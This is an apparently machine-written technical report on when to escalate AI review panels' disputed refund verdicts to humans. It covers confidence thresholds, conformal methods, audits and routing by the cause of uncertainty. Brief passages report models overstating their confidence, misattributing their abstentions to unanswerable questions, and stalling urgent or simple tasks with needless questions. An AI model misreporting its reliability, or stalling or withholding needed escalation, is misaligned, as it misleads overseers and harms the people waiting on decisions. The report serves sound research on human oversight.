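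Even with a perfect ranking, some target error rates require withholding many verdicts. Suppose the model is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the target error rate is α. In the best case, every verdict the operator withholds is an error. Withholding a share w then leaves μ − w errors among 1 − w cases, so w must be at least (μ − α)/(1 − α). For the refunds, cutting the error rate from 7.3% to 2% means withholding at least 5.4% of verdicts. In practice, this panel would have to withhold about 29%, because its probabilities only roughly separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

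Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends first calculating the minimum share of answers that must be withheld to meet an error target. In Kotte's tests, five open models got an average of 62% of factual questions wrong, so limiting errors to 10% of the answers kept would have required withholding at least 58% of all answers.

### When is a review worth its cost?

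The operator also has to choose a point on the curve. Chow's rule (1970) compares the penalty for sending a case to review with the expected penalty for the model's error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for withholding a verdict is 0.2 times the penalty for an error. The model should then return a verdict only if it gives that verdict a probability above 0.8.

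Let c_err be the cost of a wrong verdict, c_rev the cost of a review and p the probability that the model is right. The rule is to escalate when

c_err(1 − p) > c_rev

Suppose an error costs €100, a review costs €5 and the probability p that the model's verdict is correct is 0.9. Keeping the verdict then has an expected cost of €10, which is more than the cost of a review, so the case should go to a human. At these costs, the operator should keep verdicts only when p is at least 0.95.

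This assumes that the human is always right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) extends the rule to a second decider that can also be wrong. Passing on a case is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of a right verdict by more than the relative cost of asking. If the human is wrong with probability h, the operator should escalate when

c_err(1 − p) > c_rev + c_err·h

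| Human's chance of error | Expected cost of keeping the verdict | Expected cost of escalating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €10 | €5 | Escalate |
| 0.02 | €10 | €7 | Escalate |
| 0.08 | €10 | €13 | Keep the verdict |

The best coverage for the 1,000 refunds also depends on the human's accuracy. With h = 0.02, total cost is lowest at 70% coverage, where 13 errors cost €1,300 and 300 escalated refunds cost €7 each, for a total of €3,400. With h = 0.08, the lowest total is €4,600, at 90% coverage.

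The relevant h is the human's chance of error on the specific case, which may be much higher than the human's average. On the refund with the broken transcript, the model and the human both have to guess, and each is right half the time. Keeping the verdict is then cheaper, at €50 against €55 for escalating, even though the model is only guessing. A person's error rate can also change over time, for instance through fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) adapts the rule by comparing the model with the human's current reliability.

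Giving the human more information can make a review worthwhile. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a fee for each expert and each source of advice, and picks the cheapest combination. Suppose a €1 lookup in the approval log cuts the human's chance of error from 0.08 to 0.01. Escalating then costs €7 instead of €13 (€5 for the review, €1 for the lookup and €1 in expected error costs), so it is again cheaper than keeping the model's verdict, which costs €10.

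### Trust or Escalate

All of these rules require a good estimate of p. A panel's vote share is a poor one, since reviewers often make the same mistake, and a model's stated confidence can be far off. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions with images. All eight overestimated their accuracy on average, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10 percentage points and another model by nearly 60.

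Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, avoid relying on the confidence figure itself. They use it only to rank cases, and they set the threshold using human labels. Their judges pick the better of two texts. The method has four steps:

1. **Estimate confidence.** The judge sees a few examples of one annotator's choices and predicts the choice on a new pair. It repeats this with examples from other annotators, usually five in total. If these "simulated annotators" prefer answer A with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.74.
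2. **Collect labels.** Humans label about 500 pairs like those the judge will face.
3. **Set the threshold.** Starting with a very strict threshold, the operator calculates an upper bound on the judge's rate of disagreement with humans. The operator then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the target.
4. **Build a cascade.** A cheap judge goes first. Pairs below its threshold go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and the system withholds a verdict if the last judge isn't confident enough either.

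The upper bound in step 3 allows for luck in the labelled sample. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement. At one threshold, the judge decides 200 labelled pairs and disagrees with humans on 10 of them, or 5%. The bound is the highest true rate at which 10 or fewer disagreements would still occur at least 10% of the time. Here it is about 7.6%, so the threshold passes. At the next threshold, the judge decides 300 pairs and disagrees on 24. The observed rate is 8%, but the bound is 10.4%, which is over the target, so the operator goes back to the previous threshold.

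The resulting guarantee is that, with at least 90% confidence over the choice of labelled sample, the judge agrees with humans on at least 90% of the cases it decides. For a cascade of three judges, Jung and colleagues divide the 10% chance of failure equally among them. The chance that at least one threshold fails is then still at most 10%, and if none fails, the whole cascade meets the 90% agreement target.

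The experiments used a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, all now old models, and 1,000 random splits of each dataset into labelled and test cases.

| Data | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target | GPT-4 alone, threshold set without the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot conversations | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 54.4% |
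| Auto-J, a test for AI judges | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 56.5% |

Without the bound, the method missed its target in about half the runs, because the disagreement rate in a labelled sample can easily be too low by chance.

The simulated annotators reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with humans from 0.217 to 0.095 on one set of chatbot answers. Using examples with random labels instead reduced it to 0.113, which suggests that most of the gain came from varying the prompts and little from imitating real people's preferences.

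Cascades save money more reliably than they improve accuracy. On the chatbot conversations, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the decisions. Rao and Callison-Burch tested cascades that start with a cheap decision model and pass uncertain verdicts to a language model. Even when the thresholds were chosen using the correct answers, the cascades were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the second model tended to repeat the first one's errors.

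### Later tests of the method

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the test with two cascades of open models ending in GPT-OSS 120B. At least 90% of runs should have met the target of 85% agreement. With simulated annotators, 37% to 91% of runs met it, depending on the data and the cascade. A confidence score trained for each dataset raised that range to 43% to 95%.

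Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence scores that don't consistently rise with human agreement. This explanation is doubtful. Kotte proves that a search that stops at the first failed threshold remains valid even when the score is poor, as long as the labelled and new cases come from the same population. A poor score should therefore reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. Chance variation in the test samples could explain part of the shortfall, but it could hardly explain a success rate of 37%.

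Agreement targets also seem harder to meet when judges have more verdicts to choose from. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, had judges pick the best of ten answers, with a target of 81% agreement. Methods with a single threshold met the target in 48% to 79% of runs. Their method first makes a shortlist that contains the human's choice at least 90% of the time, then picks from it only when one answer is clearly ahead. This method met the target in over 90% of runs and decided more cases.

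### Conformal methods

The shortlist comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled cases to turn any score into a set of possible answers. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. These methods require only that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

For ratings, the set is an interval. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds one around a single judge's score and uses its width to measure uncertainty, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the idea to several judges. A reviewer's 4 out of 5 might become "between 3 and 5", and the operator could escalate that rating if the pass mark is 4.

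For yes-or-no verdicts, an operator might keep the cases whose set contains one verdict and escalate those whose set contains both. But the 90% applies to all the sets together. Suppose 500 of 1,000 refund cases get sets with both verdicts, which can't be wrong, and 100 of the other 500 get sets with only the wrong verdict. Then 90% of all the sets contain the right verdict, but 20% of the verdicts the operator keeps are wrong.

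*SCOPE*, by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), controls the error rate on the accepted verdicts directly. The judge compares two answers in both orders, because many judges favor whichever answer comes first or second. The method averages the two probabilities and uses the entropy of the average as the uncertainty score. It then picks the loosest threshold at which the labelled cases satisfy

errors ≤ α × (number of accepted cases) − 1

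With a 10% target and 200 accepted cases, *SCOPE* allows up to 19 errors, while the bound in *Trust or Escalate* would allow only 14. *SCOPE* can be looser because its guarantee holds on average over all the labelled samples an operator might have drawn, whereas the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* holds with 90% confidence for the sample the operator actually has. In tests with a 10% target, *SCOPE*'s average error was 9.7% to 9.9%, compared with 12% to 27% when the judges decided every case. Because these averages are so close to the limit, many individual runs probably exceeded it.

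| Coverage at a 10% target | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible verdicts, which some commercial services don't provide. Badshah and colleagues tested it only on comparisons without ties, so its coverage on refund reviews could be quite different.

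### When the cases change

Much recent work concerns new cases that don't resemble the labelled ones. The error rate can rise even if the reviewer judges each kind of case as well as before. Suppose a panel is wrong on 2% of ordinary refunds and 20% of late ones. If one refund in ten is late, the overall error rate is 3.8%. If half are late after Christmas, it is 11%. *CS-WCP* (2026) aims to keep conformal sets valid when the proportions of known groups change like this and the operator can only estimate the new proportions.

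Small changes may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others, the cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs. Larger changes can do more. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another on which the model's overall error rate was above the target, 14 of 16 transfers exceeded it. Adjusting the threshold after each labelled result didn't help. A monitor that received the right answer to every case avoided the violations by certifying none of the 16 transfers.

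Saeed and colleagues tested small models on shifts such as new topics, unfamiliar categories and missing options, with a 10% error target. Conformal sets exceeded the target in 9 to 14 of 27 tests, while a learned uncertainty score with a threshold similar to the one in *Trust or Escalate* exceeded it in only 3 to 5. But they acknowledge that no guarantee is possible for a shift the operator hasn't seen.

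Operators can detect some shifts without new labels. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of verdicts in the latest 50 cases with the usual mix. This caught 95% to 99% of the changes in the mix of right answers that other detectors missed. If a refund panel's share of "violation" verdicts doubles, the agents may be breaking the rule more often or the panel may be making more errors, and either possibility is a reason for the operator to label new cases.

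Changes to the system can also affect whether a verdict is reliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge model on a fixed set of familiar cases before using it. If only the starting point of its scale has moved, recalibration is enough. If it ranks the cases differently, the operator has to rescore them, and if it no longer distinguishes them, the operator should withhold its scores. Replacing the support agent can also be a problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that estimates can be materially wrong if a judge's error rates vary between the models it assesses. If the operator added a sentence about shipping to the refund rule, some of the old labels would become wrong.

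### When humans disagree

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* covers how often a verdict agrees with the human label, which is the majority's choice when several people have labelled a case. If 60% of managers would accept a late refund, a reviewer that always accepts such refunds gets a perfect score, even though the next manager has a 40% chance of objecting.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that confidence scores can mislead when they are calibrated to majority labels. They built an artificial dataset in which one group of cases had a 70–30 split between two labels. Fitting a standard correction to the majority labels reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.3% to 1.1% when they measured accuracy against those labels, but increased it from 6.3% to 9.6% when they used labels drawn from the actual split.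 *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) similarly finds that conformal sets calibrated on majority votes contain the true label less often than the stated rate.

The remedy can require only one label per case. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, a label from one randomly chosen annotator worked as well as the full distribution of labels. A company could record one random manager's verdict on each refund and measure how often reviewers agree with it. No reviewer could then agree with the labels on more than 60% of refunds like the late one, so a good score would lead the system to withhold its verdicts on them.

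Jung and colleagues' system already does this to some extent. On the cases it withheld, an average of 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the cases it decided. But people err or disagree more on such cases, so the h in the cost rule is probably higher there. A low score doesn't identify the cause, so all four of the original refund cases could fall below the same threshold.

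### Auditing the cases nobody escalated

No threshold catches errors that the reviewers make confidently, and an operator who looks only at escalated cases won't find out how common those errors are. Humans therefore also need to check a random sample of the confident and unanimous verdicts. Kohli's nine models were wrong on 29 of the 319 items on which they all agreed, so a random audit of 50 of those items would almost certainly have found at least one error.

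An audit's sample size limits which error rates it can rule out. If the true error rate is r, the probability of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after an audit that finds no errors, roughly 3/n. The table gives this upper limit with 95% confidence, including for audits that find errors.

| Verdicts audited | No errors found | One error | Three errors |
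|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A company that wants to rule out an error rate above 1% therefore has to audit about 300 verdicts and find no errors. The total number of verdicts hardly matters unless the sample is a large share of them.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues point out that auditing only doubtful cases would miss the confident errors. They recommend dividing cases into confidence bands, sampling at random within each band and weighting the results by the size of the bands. Suppose the company escalates only 3–2 votes, leaving 9,000 refunds decided 5–0 and 1,000 decided 4–1. It audits 100 of each and finds 2 errors among the 5–0 decisions and 15 among the 4–1 decisions. The estimated error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.3%. Pooling the two samples without weighting would give 17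 in 200, or 8.5%.

The confidence scores don't have to be accurate for this to work, but how the sample is divided among the confidence bands matters. When Choi, Kuai and colleagues used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a test, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each band in proportion to its size and 4.6 points when they sampled the same number from each band.

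The paper also examines whether a second model could do most of the checking. Humans would still have to measure how often that model accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Even under favorable assumptions, using the second model took fewer human labels than a direct audit for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions, and for none on questions with images.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports an audit of this kind for a system that analyzes brain scans. The researchers checked a random 20% of the AI judges' scores, 272 in all, and confirmed 261. The other 11 were off by one step on the scale, but none of these errors changed whether a claim counted as supported. By the calculation above, this rules out a rate of such changes above about 1.1%. However, the researchers checked each item against the judge's recorded verdict, and seeing a verdict first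 may incline people to agree with it.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they are wrong on 2% of cases, they will report about 20 errors in 1,000 correct verdicts, so a second person should check any error they report. An audit describes only the period it covers. At ten refunds a day, collecting 300 takes a month, and the mix of refunds or the model may have changed by then.

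## Does knowing the cause improve the decision to escalate?

A confidence threshold picks out the disputed refunds that the panel shouldn't decide, but it sends them all to the same human reviewer, whatever remedy each one needs.

*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) separates two causes of uncertainty in software that reads facial expressions. A mixed expression and an image unlike the training data both produce high uncertainty, so any threshold on a single score rejects both. Two scores with separate thresholds let the system treat them differently.

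Mixing causes also makes the score less useful. In another version of their study, with 16 measures and five models, Goloburda and colleagues found that every measure predicted errors less well on average when some questions were ambiguous or had several right answers. The models looked too uncertain on questions with several right answers and too certain on ambiguous ones. A single threshold would therefore escalate some defensible verdicts and fail to escalate some that depend on an unstated reading of the rule.

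Knowing why AI reviewers disagree could help decide which cases to escalate and direct each one to someone who can resolve it. Most available experiments test only the choice of cases.

### Cause flags in content moderation

Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the moderation company Zefr, tested cause labels as part of an escalation system. A regression model, trained on past answers with known labels, predicts whether the moderation model's answer is right. It uses the probabilities of the possible answers, the moderation model's stated confidence, and flags for the two inconclusive answers, "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". A human reviews the case if the predicted chance of a right answer is below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold to minimize cost, with a review costing about 0.64 times as much as an error.

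They compared this with simpler thresholds on the answer probabilities alone. On a text dataset with gpt-4o-mini as the moderation model, the reported cost fell from $132 with the best simple threshold to $38, and escalations fell from 331 to 148.

The cost figures are misleading, however, because the formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It leaves the error out of the losses and then subtracts its cost again. The paper's accuracy scores imply how many of the 150 errors each method caught, so the costs can be recalculated.

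| Method | Escalated | Errors caught | Reported cost | Cost with each saving counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best simple threshold | 331 | 117 | $132 | about $207 |
| Second model | 148 | 105 | $38 | about $118 |

The second model still costs much less than the simple threshold, but only slightly less than never escalating. At these prices, a review pays for itself only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Of the verdicts the second model escalated, 71% were wrong, compared with 35% for the simple threshold.

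The comparison also depends on the prices of errors and reviews. If an error costs €100 and a review €5, as in the refund example, the same decisions would cost €5,240 with the second model and €4,955 with the simple threshold, which caught 12 more errors. The second model would probably be cheaper again once the operator chose new thresholds, because it separates right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.93 against 0.84). Bachar and colleagues report costs for other price ratios, but those figures don't follow from their formula. For gpt-4o-mini, the cost falls from 78 to 38 as reviews become more expensive, then rises to 178.

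Results on short videos were mixed. The reported cost fell from $37 to $22 for gpt-4o-mini, but two Qwen models did no better than with the best simple threshold, and a Llama model did slightly worse. Each video test contained only 45 errors, so small differences are weak evidence.

Bachar and colleagues tested the cause flags by removing them and retraining the second model. Costs rose clearly for two Gemini models, although the paper shows this only in a bar chart. Inconclusive answers made up less than 5% of the data, which limits how much the flags could affect the results. Removing the flags also removed the information that the moderation model's answer was inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowing *why* it was inconclusive helped. A better test would keep one general "inconclusive" flag and remove only the distinction between problems of evidence and problems of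 definition.

Bachar and colleagues didn't test their proposal to send cases with missing evidence and cases with policy gaps to different people. In their experiment, every escalated case received the same kind of review at the same price.

### Is the judge ignorant, or do the experts disagree?

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, takes a different approach. Lail, who works at the evaluation company Composo AI, wants to spend a limited number of expert labels where they teach the most. The method estimates how experts would divide over a case and how well the system knows that division:

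1. **Prediction.** The AI judge predicts what share of experts would choose each verdict. For a late refund, it might predict that half of all managers would accept.
2. **Trust.** A regression on past labels estimates how many real labels this prediction is worth. If it is worth four, the method starts with two imaginary votes to accept and two to refuse.
3. **Labels.** The method adds any real labels to the imaginary ones. If 16 managers have split 8–8, the total becomes 10–10.

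The entropy of the resulting shares is the total uncertainty, which has two parts. One is the expected disagreement among experts. The other is ignorance, measured by how much one more label is expected to reveal about how experts are actually divided.

| Late refund | Votes, imaginary and real | Total uncertainty, bits | Expected disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manager has labelled it | 2–2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
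| 16 managers have split 8–8 | 10–10 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Both refunds have the same total uncertainty, but one more label would give more than four times as much information about the refund that nobody has labelled.

Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice whose true biases were known. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Some descriptions gave no information, while others gave almost everything needed. The estimate of ignorance tracked the judge's actual error (rank correlation 0.66) rather than the true spread of the rolls (0.08). The estimate of disagreement tracked the spread (0.45) rather than the error (−0.12). The test somewhat favored the method, because the regression also received a label showing how informative each description was, which an operator would rarely have for a refund file.

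Escalating the cases with the lowest stated confidence worked no better than choosing at random. The judge's stated confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100 when the description gave no information, 0.4 when it revealed only that the die was weighted, and 14.8 when the information was nearly complete. Yet the judge's error was about the same in the first two situations and almost zero in the last. The high confidence in the first situation may have reflected certainty that equal odds were the sensible guess for an unknown die, rather than knowledge of the die's bias.

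The next test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The method started with between zero and ten labels for each pair. Each selection rule then picked 10% of the pairs for more labelling, and Lail measured how much closer the estimated shares came to the real ones.

| Pairs chosen for labelling | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
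| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well, and the difference of 0.7 could easily be due to chance. The regression gave nearly every prediction the same weight, equal to about five labels, so its ranking mostly followed the label counts. Lail had planned to use a different score as the main measure, but it removed 12.7 units of error, which wasn't clearly better than total uncertainty.

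According to Lail's analysis, ranking by ignorance and ranking by total uncertainty nearly agree when every case has the same amount of evidence. New refunds all start with no labels, so the method would help live escalation only if the regression could identify the refunds where the judge's ignorance is high. The ChaosNLI test barely examined whether it can.

### Should contested cases go to a human?

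Lail recommends collecting labels for cases the judge doesn't understand, not for cases that divide experts. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) recommends nearly the reverse. It suggests training the model on more examples where the model is confused, and asking a human about cases on which people legitimately disagree, since those need a judgment call.

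The recommendations have different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. If 60% of managers would accept the late refund, one more manager's label adds little information about how managers are split, but the head of customer policy can still decide which aim should take priority.

### Can a reviewer explain its own doubt?

The flags in Bachar and colleagues' system are the moderation model's own explanations of its uncertainty. An operator who routes cases by such flags needs to know whether they are accurate.

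In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic questions that were all definitely true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

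When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. Asked why they had abstained, they attributed 94.6% to 100% of the cases to the question being unanswerable and almost none to their own limits. Every question had an answer, so that explanation was always wrong. Guessing would be right half the time, so 66% suggests that the models could solve only about a third of these questions. The models were small, and the extra option had little effect on questions with four choices, so the problem may be milder elsewhere. But a refund verdict is also a choice between two options. A panel allowed to answer "inconclusive definition" could report gaps in a clear rule, and the rule's author would then look for a problem that doesn't exist.

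Asking agents more specific questions about their uncertainty can help. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents give one score for how unclear the request was and another for their confidence in the next action. Half of the tasks lacked a necessary detail. These agents were better at asking for clarification when it was needed than agents that gave a single score, but they completed slightly fewer tasks (27.0% versus 28.6%).

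The quality of the self-report varied with the task. On household tasks, 94% of GPT-5.1's requests for clarification were justified, and it caught 48% of the unclear tasks. On shopping tasks, the figures were 27% and 11%. Part of the overall gain may come from the prompt, which told these agents to ask whenever the score for an unclear request reached 0.5.

Some self-reports help identify which cases deserve a closer look. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave a range around each score. Sending the cases with the widest ranges to a better judge captured 26% of the possible gain, compared with 5% from choosing cases by the gap between scores. Scoring each answer five times and using the spread of the scores worked about as well, so an operator can get a similar benefit without relying on the judge's self-report.

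Even a dishonest self-report can be useful if it is consistently related to errors. In one of Lail's simulations, the judge stated high confidence when it was likely to be wrong and low confidence when it was likely to be right. The regression learned to treat high confidence as a sign of error, with almost no loss in performance. It failed only when confidence was unrelated to the quality of the predictions and no other signal was available. Bachar and colleagues' second model has the same safeguard, because it learns from labelled cases how much weight to give each flag. An operator who sends every case flagged "inconclusive definition" straight to the rule's author lacks this safeguard.

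The causes that AI reviewers give for their disagreement work best as suggestions to test. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) does this for questions. Its method uses a model's varied answers to infer whether the question is ambiguous or the model lacks knowledge, then clarifies the question and asks again. Uncertainty fell most where the method had identified ambiguity, as expected if the diagnosis was usually right. If a refund reviewer reports a gap in the rule, the operator can ask which word is unclear, supply each reading and check whether the verdict changes.

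Operators can also measure how often these accounts are right by planting known defects. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) provides a benchmark of this kind, in which uncertainty comes from missing documents, an ambiguous question or the model's limited ability. A company could delete the approval from 50 old refund files, remove a definition from the rule in another 50, and count how often the reviewers name the right problem.

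### Routing by cause against a confidence threshold

No published 2026 study seems to have compared routing by cause with a plain confidence threshold for a panel of AI reviewers. The closest comparison tested single AI agents on simulated healthcare work. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 scenarios, such as a patient asking for a repeat prescription. They also made versions with missing, outdated or conflicting information, or with a warning sign that arrived late. The agent could answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. They weighted a missed escalation five times as heavily as an unnecessary one.

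The researchers tuned a confidence threshold on eight of the 40 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. It didn't improve the decisions of any of the five models. Simple text searches for signs of missing information, conflict or high risk worked much better. With these signs added, the share of required escalations that the models missed fell from 32–97% to 12–24%, while unnecessary escalations rose from at most 2% to 7–17%. Adding the model's confidence to the signs didn't consistently help.

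This result is fragile. Zheng and colleagues wrote the search terms knowing the scenarios, and when they replaced the terms with paraphrases, such as "unspecified" for "not stated", the searches found none of the paraphrases. One pattern meant to catch a numb arm also matched "pharmacy, lot number". For the largest model, the gain disappeared on cases with only one acceptable action. The system also added the signs into a single risk score, so the study shows that signs of a cause can help choose which cases to escalate, but not that cases with different causes should go to different people.

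*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that chose where to seek help based on the cause of its uncertainty. The agent could act, ask the customer or check the company's records. It generated five interpretations of the customer's goal and compared the actions that each would call for. If the actions differed, it asked the customer. If the action stayed uncertain even under a fixed interpretation, it checked the records.

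On 240 decisions from airline cases, this method scored 74% on a measure that weights the three choices equally, while a model asked to pick one of the choices scored 54%.

| Method | Average success on retail and airline tasks |
|---|---|
| No extra questions or checks | 17.4% |
| Only check the records | 22.9% |
| Only ask the customer | 25.2% |
| Ask a model which to do | 25.8% |
| Route by the estimated cause | 28.2% |

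Routing by cause did best overall, but its lead over the simpler router was small for a test with 165 tasks, and checking the records alone did slightly better on airline tasks. Each routing decision also took about 30 model calls. Li and colleagues didn't test a plain confidence threshold, so it's unclear how much of the gain a single score would have achieved.

### A procedure for disputed refunds

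The tests in the earlier sections can form a sequence, although no study has tried the whole of it. The company saves the panel's independent votes and then works through these steps, stopping as soon as one resolves the dispute:

1. **Check the facts.** Software looks for a valid approval in the file and the log. If it finds one, the company corrects the reviewers that missed it and needs no human.
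2. **Supply the evidence.** If the approval is neither present nor ruled out, the panel judges one version of the file with an approval and one without. If the verdict changes, the company gets the real record or asks the manager.
3. **Test readings of the rule.** The panel applies the rule with shipping included, with shipping excluded, and in a paraphrase that leaves the question open. If only the clarified versions settle the vote, the question goes to the rule's author.
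4. **Compare value weights.** Each reviewer reports whether the refund is compassionate and whether it treats customers equally. The panel also judges edited files in which the two aims no longer conflict. If the reviewers agree on everything except the balance, the head of customer policy decides.
5. **Route what remains.** A human reviewer receives any other case for which a review is worth its cost, along with the results of the tests.

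Checking facts first takes little effort and can make later steps unnecessary. For example, if a recorded approval settles a refund whether or not shipping counts, there is no need to decide whether shipping counts. Li and colleagues instead resolve unclear goals first, because the goal can determine which fact to look up. That order also makes sense for refunds if, for example, the rule doesn't make clear which manager has to approve.

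Urgent cases should skip the sequence of tests. In Zheng and colleagues' scenarios, Llama 3.2 3B asked for clarification in 70% of the cases that required immediate escalation. Another model recognised palpitations, tremor and weight loss as signs of a thyroid emergency but asked a question before refilling the prescription. If a refund looks like part of an ongoing fraud, the company should stop the payment and escalate the case to a person before running any tests.

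### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The table assumes five reviewers and three runs for every changed file or rule.

| Step | Cost | Possible wrong diagnosis | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the facts | A log search and up to two new verdicts | The search accepts an approval for another refund | An unapproved payment goes through |
| Supply the evidence | 30 verdicts and a lookup | The company takes a missing record as proof that nobody approved | It reports a violation that didn't happen |
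| Test readings | 45 verdicts and the author's time | A value choice looks like unclear wording | Someone without authority sets policy for all later refunds |
| Compare value weights | 10 short answers, 30 verdicts and the policy head's time | A reviewer that overlooked earlier refusals seems to hold different values | The policy head settles a dispute that doesn't exist, and the faulty reviewer stays in use |
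| Route what remains | €5 for a review, plus the risk of human error | The human lacks the same fact as the panel | A guess gains the authority of a human decision |

Asking the wrong source also wastes the customer's time. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent stalled the task by asking a traveller for a ticket number it could have looked up. In another, the agent checked the available flights but never asked what the traveller meant by a "later" one, and booked the wrong flight.

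A full sequence takes a little over 100 verdicts, or slightly more than €1 at one cent each. Suppose the average is €1 because many disputes end early, and the procedure closes half of all disputes without a human. The other half go to a reviewer who charges €5 and makes a €100 error 2% of the time, for an expected cost of €7. If the procedure is wrong on a share e of the disputes it closes, the average cost per dispute is

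1 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 100e = 4.5 + 50e

Sending every dispute to the reviewer costs €7, so the procedure saves money only if e is below 5%. This calculation leaves out the time of the rule's author and the policy head, and including it would lower the limit further.

A wrong diagnosis can do more harm when it is used to change the rule. If the shipping question comes up in 20 refunds a month, adding a correct sentence to the rule saves up to 20 reviews, or €140 a month. Adding a wrong sentence that produces 20 wrong verdicts costs €2,000 a month. The panel may also apply the wrong sentence unanimously, so no split vote would reveal the mistake. The rule's author should therefore confirm every change, even when the tests point clearly to one gap.

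A company can check whether the procedure works before relying on it by running the tests on every disputed refund while still sending each one to a human who doesn't see the results. If the procedure would have closed 59 disputes and a careful check finds no mistakes, an error rate above 5% is unlikely. The company can also use these records to see how many of those disputes a plain confidence threshold would have settled correctly, and at what cost.

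## What does it cost to escalate too much?

Suppose a company handles 10,000 refunds a day, and a human would need to correct the panel's verdict on 1% of them, or 100. A flag for doubtful cases catches 90% of these 100 refunds but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900. It sends 90 + 990 = 1,080 refunds to human reviewers every day, and only 90, about 8%, needed correction.

Most of the alarms are false because refunds that don't need a human outnumber those that do by 99 to 1. For the same reason, reducing false alarms shortens the queue far more than catching extra errors lengthens it.

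| Needed cases caught | Other cases wrongly flagged | Refunds sent to a human | Share that needed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1,080 | 8% |
| 99% | 10% | 1,089 | 9% |
| 90% | 2% | 288 | 31% |

At the earlier prices of €5 for a review and €100 for an error, the 1,080 reviews cost €5,400. They prevent €9,000 in errors if the human reviewers correct all 90, but if the reviewers correct fewer than 60% of them, the reviews cost more than they save. Whether the company escalates too much therefore depends on how well people review a long queue of mostly harmless cases.

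### Time, delay, attention and unrepaired rules

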